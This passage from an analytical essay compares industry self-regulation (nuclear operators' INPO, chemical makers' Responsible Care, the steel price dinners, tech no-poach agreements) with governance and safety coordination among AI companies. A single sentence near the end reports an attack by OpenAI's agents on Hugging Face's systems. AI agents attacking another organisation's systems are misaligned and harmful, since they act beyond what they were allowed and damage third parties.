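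### Changes since the crisis

In March 2024 OpenAI added three directors, including Desmond-Hellmann, and returned Altman to the board. It also adopted a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and set up a whistleblower hotline. Nadella had complained that "surprises are bad" (Jones, 2023, in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*), and Microsoft's temporary observer seat partly addressed this complaint. OpenAI later created its Safety and Security Committee.

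None of these changes has faced a comparable public test. The committee isn't known to have halted a model, and the board isn't known to have tried to remove Altman again. Summers resigned in November 2025 for a reason unrelated to AI, his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The board rejected Musk's 2025 bid for OpenAI, which closely resembled the takeover in Hart and Zingales's example. But Altman also opposed the bid, so the directors didn't have to overrule him.

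In May 2026, a jury rejected Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The verdict didn't settle whether the board had been right either, because Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's charitable purpose and the money people had made from it. Musk plans to appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026).

The nonprofit can still dismiss the commercial company's directors, but most of the nonprofit's own directors also sit on the company's board. To replace that whole board, they would have to vote to remove themselves from it.

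## Elite networks and self-restraint in other industries

The leading AI companies have competed for about a decade at most, and their promises to restrain themselves are newer. Other industries have longer records. Nuclear operators and chemical makers promised to be safer, steel makers agreed not to undercut one another, and several Silicon Valley companies agreed not to recruit one another's staff. In each case the heads of the companies knew each other, and researchers or courts later examined what they did.

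### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Other reactors from the same manufacturer had to shut for changes, and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), stopped issuing new operating licences for months, so one utility's accident hurt the others too. Later that year the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Every company with a licence to run a US nuclear plant has belonged to it ever since, and its board consists of its own head and chief executives from the member companies.

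INPO's inspection teams include specialists from other utilities, so people who run reactors judge one another's work. In 2011 the teams inspected 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. INPO gives each plant a numerical score. It presents the results to the chief executives in front of their peers, which embarrasses those at the bottom (Rees, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994)). Between inspections, managers can also compare their plants with the rest of the industry using monthly data on equipment, power output and incidents (American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026)).

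If embarrassing a chief executive fails, INPO can take its concerns to the company's board and then suspend the company's membership. In 1987, the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO sent the owner's board a harsh assessment of the plant's management, and the company's chairman and president both left in 1988.

INPO sends its evaluations to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities own, and the results affect what each member pays for insurance. A mutual insurer's members cover one another's losses, so each has a reason to want the others inspected. Federal law strengthens this incentive by making every reactor owner contribute if an accident anywhere in the country causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers.

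The NRC backs up INPO's oversight. When INPO finds a problem that a utility is legally required to report, it tells the utility, and if the utility doesn't report it, INPO makes sure the NRC hears of the violation. But INPO's standards go beyond the law. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, calling INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

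The industry's record improved. In 1980 US reactors produced about 56 percent of the electricity they could have generated at full power all year, and by 2000 they produced about 88 percent, according to the US Energy Information Administration. By the industry's count, unplanned emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. In its own account, published in an NRC report on nuclear safety, INPO said workers' radiation doses and industrial accidents were near their lowest levels ever at the end of 2024. INPO also acknowledged that emergency shutdowns had risen in late 2023 and early 2024, and that a plan to halve serious events from their 2021 level was "proving to be challenging".

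INPO's contribution to this is hard to isolate because every utility joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and operators gained experience. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found that reactors ran about 10 percent better after states opened electricity markets to competition and a few companies bought many of the plants. Safety also partly paid for itself. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million.

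High output is also an imperfect measure of safety. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The owner had resisted an earlier shutdown for inspection, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage. INPO keeps its reports confidential so that staff will speak frankly, but this also prevents outsiders from checking how often it misses something.

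The arrangement may be weakening. Dozens of companies, many of them founded by technology entrepreneurs, now want to build new kinds of reactors. Camacho reports that in April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another of the nine, Oklo, which Sam Altman supports, hoped to join. The NRC also planned to inspect plants less often, which Nieh partly justified by the industry's strong safety culture. If INPO works because the NRC can step in, a weaker NRC could undermine that culture.

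### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Chemical makers had a similar reason to act together. In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and polls showed that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. In October 1989 the main US trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to accept. Nash points out that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe.

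The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company had to keep reducing its waste but could choose how much and which kind, so using less office paper could count. Companies graded their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". After a decade, the association had never expelled a member for falling short of the codes.

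In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether informal pressure was enough to make self-regulation work in the chemical industry. US factories have had to report their toxic chemical releases to the government since 1987, and King and Lenox used ten years of these reports from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 were in Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program, in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

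They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, using the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of each size and industry would normally release, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that amount.

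Companies that joined were already dirtier than similar companies that didn't, and after 1990 they improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between individual companies, but few companies joined or left during those years, so that test had little data to draw on. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that membership made companies worse, but more confident that it hadn't made them better.

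The industry's toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half over the period. Improvement sped up after Responsible Care began, but this happened among non-members, so the industry's totals alone give a misleading picture of the program's effect. Lenox credited the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, Duke Chronicle (2002) reported.

King and Lenox suspected that some companies had joined to deflect criticism. A dirty company gains the most from a respectable label and then faces less pressure to clean up. But members may simply have reported their releases more carefully and so looked dirtier, or they may have made the easy cuts before 1990. The codes also covered matters that weren't in the data, such as preparing for emergencies.

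The association responded by tightening the scheme. By 2002 it had replaced the codes with a single management system and begun to require outside verification of members' security measures. It later required outside auditors to certify the management system. King wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had played a direct role in the reform. There is much less evidence about how the audits affected pollution than about the failure that led to them. An auditor can confirm that a company has procedures for managing its waste, but the company can follow good procedures and still release as much as before.

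### The steel dinners

On November 20, 1907, during a financial panic, Elbert Gary invited the heads of companies that made 90 percent of the country's iron and steel to dinner at the Waldorf Astoria hotel in New York. Gary was chairman of U.S. Steel, by far the largest producer. *The Gary Dinners and the Meaning of Concerted Action* (Page, 2009) uses the guests' later testimony to reconstruct what happened next.

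Gary urged his guests to stay calm and not to chase orders by cutting prices. The guests set up a committee for each type of product. Each company told the committee what it planned to charge, and the companies usually named the same price. Gary believed the arrangement would be illegal only if they exchanged promises, so nobody promised anything. A lawyer later asked one executive whether he had relied on faith that the others would keep to their prices. He replied, "Mostly hope", but he and the larger companies had kept to theirs.

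This worked for a while. In April 1908 steel mills were producing at barely half the rate of the previous year, yet the average price of finished steel hardly moved for the rest of the year, according to Time. Page describes prices as somewhat less stable, with smaller companies' discounts forcing the leading producers to announce price cuts in June.

By February 1909 U.S. Steel had lost patience with the discounters, and Gary announced that it would stop sharing information and act independently. Prices fell sharply, and U.S. Steel took most of the new orders. That October the other producers gave Gary a dinner and a silver loving cup, and one speaker praised him for advice that "has made us a great deal of money". U.S. Steel's largest subsidiary soon raised the prices of several products to about their level before the price war. At another dinner in 1911, Gary told his guests that their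 honour bound them more tightly than any contract could.

The price war makes it hard to tell how much honour mattered. A company that had just lost customers to U.S. Steel had good reason to keep its prices up, whether or not its executives had attended Gary's dinners. Some economists think U.S. Steel was large enough to lead prices without the dinners. But the meetings helped companies find out who was discounting and stopped customers from bargaining with invented offers from competitors.

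The government sued to break up U.S. Steel in October 1911. In 1920 the Supreme Court held that the company's dinners with rival steelmakers had amounted to price fixing, but it declined to break up U.S. Steel. The Court reasoned that the company wasn't a monopoly because it had needed its rivals' help to control prices.

### Agreements not to recruit

Between about 2005 and 2009, leaders of Silicon Valley companies limited competition for employees. Apple, Google, Intel, Adobe, Intuit, Pixar and Lucasfilm made six agreements, each between two of the companies, not to approach each other's employees. Engineers who later sued alleged that each agreement involved either a company run by Steve Jobs, who led both Apple and Pixar, or one that shared a director with Apple, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Supplemental Motion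 for Class Certification* (2013).

Eric Schmidt was chief executive of Google and a director of Apple. Bill Campbell, whose board seats at Apple and Intuit may have helped spread the idea of paying a dividend, also advised Google. Paul Otellini ran Intel and was a director of Google. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Approval of Settlements* quotes at length from the companies' emails, which show how the three men used these positions.

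When Jobs didn't answer a Google executive who wanted to hire an engineer connected with Apple, the executive asked Campbell to contact Jobs, who replied the same day. When Google's recruiters called Intel's staff, Otellini complained to Schmidt, who promised to fire any recruiter who had called them. Otellini told a colleague that he had only "a handshake 'no recruit' between eric and myself" and didn't want it widely known. Google dismissed one recruiter within an hour of a complaint from Jobs and dropped plans for a Paris engineering office because he objected to three of the people it wanted to hire.

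This is much more direct evidence than researchers usually have that shared directors can change what companies do. But fear also played a part. Jobs told Google's co-founder Sergey Brin that hiring from one of Apple's teams "means war". Adobe's chief executive worried that, without an agreement, Jobs would go after Adobe's best people just to prove a point.

Two companies refused to take part. Jobs threatened the phone maker Palm with a patent lawsuit, and Palm's chief executive answered that the proposal was "not only wrong, it is likely illegal". Google considered asking for a truce from Sheryl Sandberg, who had just left Google to become Facebook's chief operating officer. Facebook refused and kept recruiting, and in 2010 Google raised base pay by 10 percent for all its salaried employees.

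The US Department of Justice began investigating in 2009, and the companies agreed to stop without admitting wrongdoing. Gibson (2024), in *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley*, compared salaries at these companies with salaries elsewhere, before and after the investigation, and estimated that the agreements had lowered pay by 5.6 percent. The affected workers lost about $28,000 each over five years, or at least $3.1 billion in total (Upjohn Institute's *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction*).

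Intuit, Lucasfilm and Pixar settled the engineers' lawsuit for $20 million. Judge Lucy Koh rejected the other four companies' first offer of $324.5 million as too low. In September 2015 she approved a $415 million settlement for a class that originally had more than 64,000 members, according to FordHarrison, a law firm. The companies paid back about 14 cents for every dollar their workers had lost, so they probably came out ahead even after being caught.

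Through the steel dinners and these agreements, companies gave up a kind of competition that was expensive for all of them, and their customers or employees paid for it. Neither counts as self-restraint in the sense of a costly step to make a product safer. Opponents of an antitrust exemption for AI companies fear that it would lead to similar arrangements.

### Does a connected elite take a longer view?

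Some sociologists have made a more hopeful argument about business leaders who know one another. Michael Useem interviewed senior executives and directors in the United States and Britain for *The Inner Circle* (1984). He concluded that people who sat on several large companies' boards, unlike those who served only one company, heard about many industries' problems and came to care about the long-term position of business as a whole. They might oppose a policy that helped their own company if it would turn the public against big companies in general.

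If Useem is right, a director who also sits on the boards of a bank and a hospital company is likely to think harder about an AI accident than one who knows only the AI company. The reasoning resembles the case for broad shareholders, except that the director is influenced by what he hears and whom he wants to impress rather than by his investments.

Mark Mizruchi, who had earlier reviewed the research on interlocks, developed the idea into a history in *The Fracturing of the American Corporate Elite* (2013). In the decades after the Second World War, he argues, the leaders of the largest American companies were fairly moderate. Many accepted unions, high taxes and a large role for government, and worked out common positions in groups such as the Committee for Economic Development. He attributes their moderation to an active government, strong unions, and the big banks, whose boards brought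 together executives from many industries. All three weakened from the 1970s, and the takeovers of the 1980s removed many of the executives. Their successors won tax cuts and lighter regulation for their own companies but, in Mizruchi's view, lost the ability to act together on national problems such as health care costs and public debt.

The timing weakens the case that shared directors produced the moderation. Mizruchi says business leaders had become less moderate by the 1980s, but much of the decline in shared directors that Chu and Davis (2016) measured came after 2000. Bank boards lost their central place in the network earlier, which fits his account better. Even so, two of his three causes, government and unions, were outside pressures, so executives may have been moderate because they had to be and stopped when the pressure eased.

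Useem's evidence is also mixed. The well-connected executives he interviewed helped to organise business's political campaigns of the 1970s and early 1980s, which supported lower taxes and weaker regulation under Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher. They took a long view of what was good for business, as Gary had for the steel industry, but many unions and environmental groups thought these policies were bad for everyone else.

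Another problem is that boards may have invited people who were already tactful and moderate, in which case serving on a board didn't create that attitude. Most of the evidence also concerns what executives said or which policies they endorsed. Supporting a tax in a committee report costs a company nothing until the tax passes, and then its competitors pay it too. When an AI laboratory delays a model on its own, its competitors don't share the burden.

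### What separated the successes from the failures

| | Nuclear operators | Chemical makers, 1990s | Steel makers | No-recruiting agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could one company's conduct hurt the others? | Yes, through an accident | Yes, through the industry's reputation | Yes, by pulling prices down | Yes, by pushing pay up |
| Could the others see who broke ranks? | Yes, from inspections and shared data | Hardly, since members graded themselves | Usually, from customers and rivals | Yes, when staff reported calls |
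| What happened to a company that did? | Higher premiums, pressure on its board, possible suspension | Offers of help | A price war | Threats of retaliation |
| Where did the government stand? | Behind the scheme | Not involved in enforcement | Against it | Against it |
| Did companies hold back? | Probably | No more than non-members | Yes, with interruptions | Yes |

Shared danger was not enough on its own. Chemical makers faced it, and their scheme still failed. They had no way to identify cheaters and no penalty for cheating. King and Lenox reached a similar view by comparing their results with Rees's account of INPO, and suggested that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders". Four cases can't prove this, especially because researchers tend to write about schemes that worked very well or very badly.

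The table also suggests when a government has to help. Steel makers and technology companies kept to their agreements even though the law was against them, because each company earned more if all of them held back and could punish a rival that didn't. Companies rarely earn more by agreeing to be safer. Steel makers could also easily punish a rival by competing again, and customers gained from the price war of 1909. But if an AI company raced ahead to punish a rival for breaking a safety agreement, it would add to the danger the agreement was meant to reduce.

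### What AI companies had in place in late 2026

An accident at one AI company could hurt or help its rivals, depending on how the government and customers respond. Suppose a serious accident at company A has a probability p of leading the government to halt all similar models, costing company B $20 billion. Otherwise, A's frightened customers would switch to B and bring it $5 billion. B's expected gain, in billions of dollars, is 5(1 − p) − 20p, or 5 − 25p. On average, B gains $2.5 billion if p is 10 percent and loses the same amount if p is 30 percent. B has a financial reason to police A only if p is above 20 percent.

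Reactor owners have known since 1979 that an accident elsewhere can halt their own plans, and their shared insurance makes them pay part of its cost. AI companies had no such insurance scheme. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face's systems alarmed Dario Amodei, but it didn't shut down other companies' products. This condition was therefore only partly met, more through leaders' fears than through actual effects on their businesses.

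Measurement was also at an early stage. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit, and the auditors due under the White House Accord, could do for AI what INPO's inspectors do for reactors, but they lacked a measure like emergency shutdowns, which every plant counts in the same way. AI companies were still arguing over the pace measure OpenAI had proposed in November, and their safety policies used different thresholds. Without a common standard, an auditor can tell whether a company follows its own rules, as Responsible Care's auditors do, but not whether it is safer than its rivals.

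AI companies had no way to penalise one another. The Accord was voluntary, and the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning hadn't opened yet. INPO shows that such a body could penalise companies without fining them, by showing each company's results to all the chief executives, sending poor results to the company's directors and sharing them with insurers. Directors would be more likely to act on a poor result where they can easily replace the chief executive than at Meta or SpaceX, which are controlled by their founders.

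Congress had not created a regulator for AI like the NRC, which licenses every reactor and can order any of them to shut down. California's fines for violating its law on safety frameworks were very small for companies that raise tens of billions of dollars. The planned standards body was to operate without government oversight. That would make it more like Responsible Care than INPO, which has to make sure violations reach the regulator.

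Competition is the largest difference between the two industries. When utilities founded INPO, most of them sold electricity in separate territories at prices that state officials set. A utility that shut a plant for repairs lost money, but its customers couldn't switch to another utility. INPO's members could share what they knew because they had little business to win from each other. An AI company that delays a model, by contrast, can lose customers within weeks.
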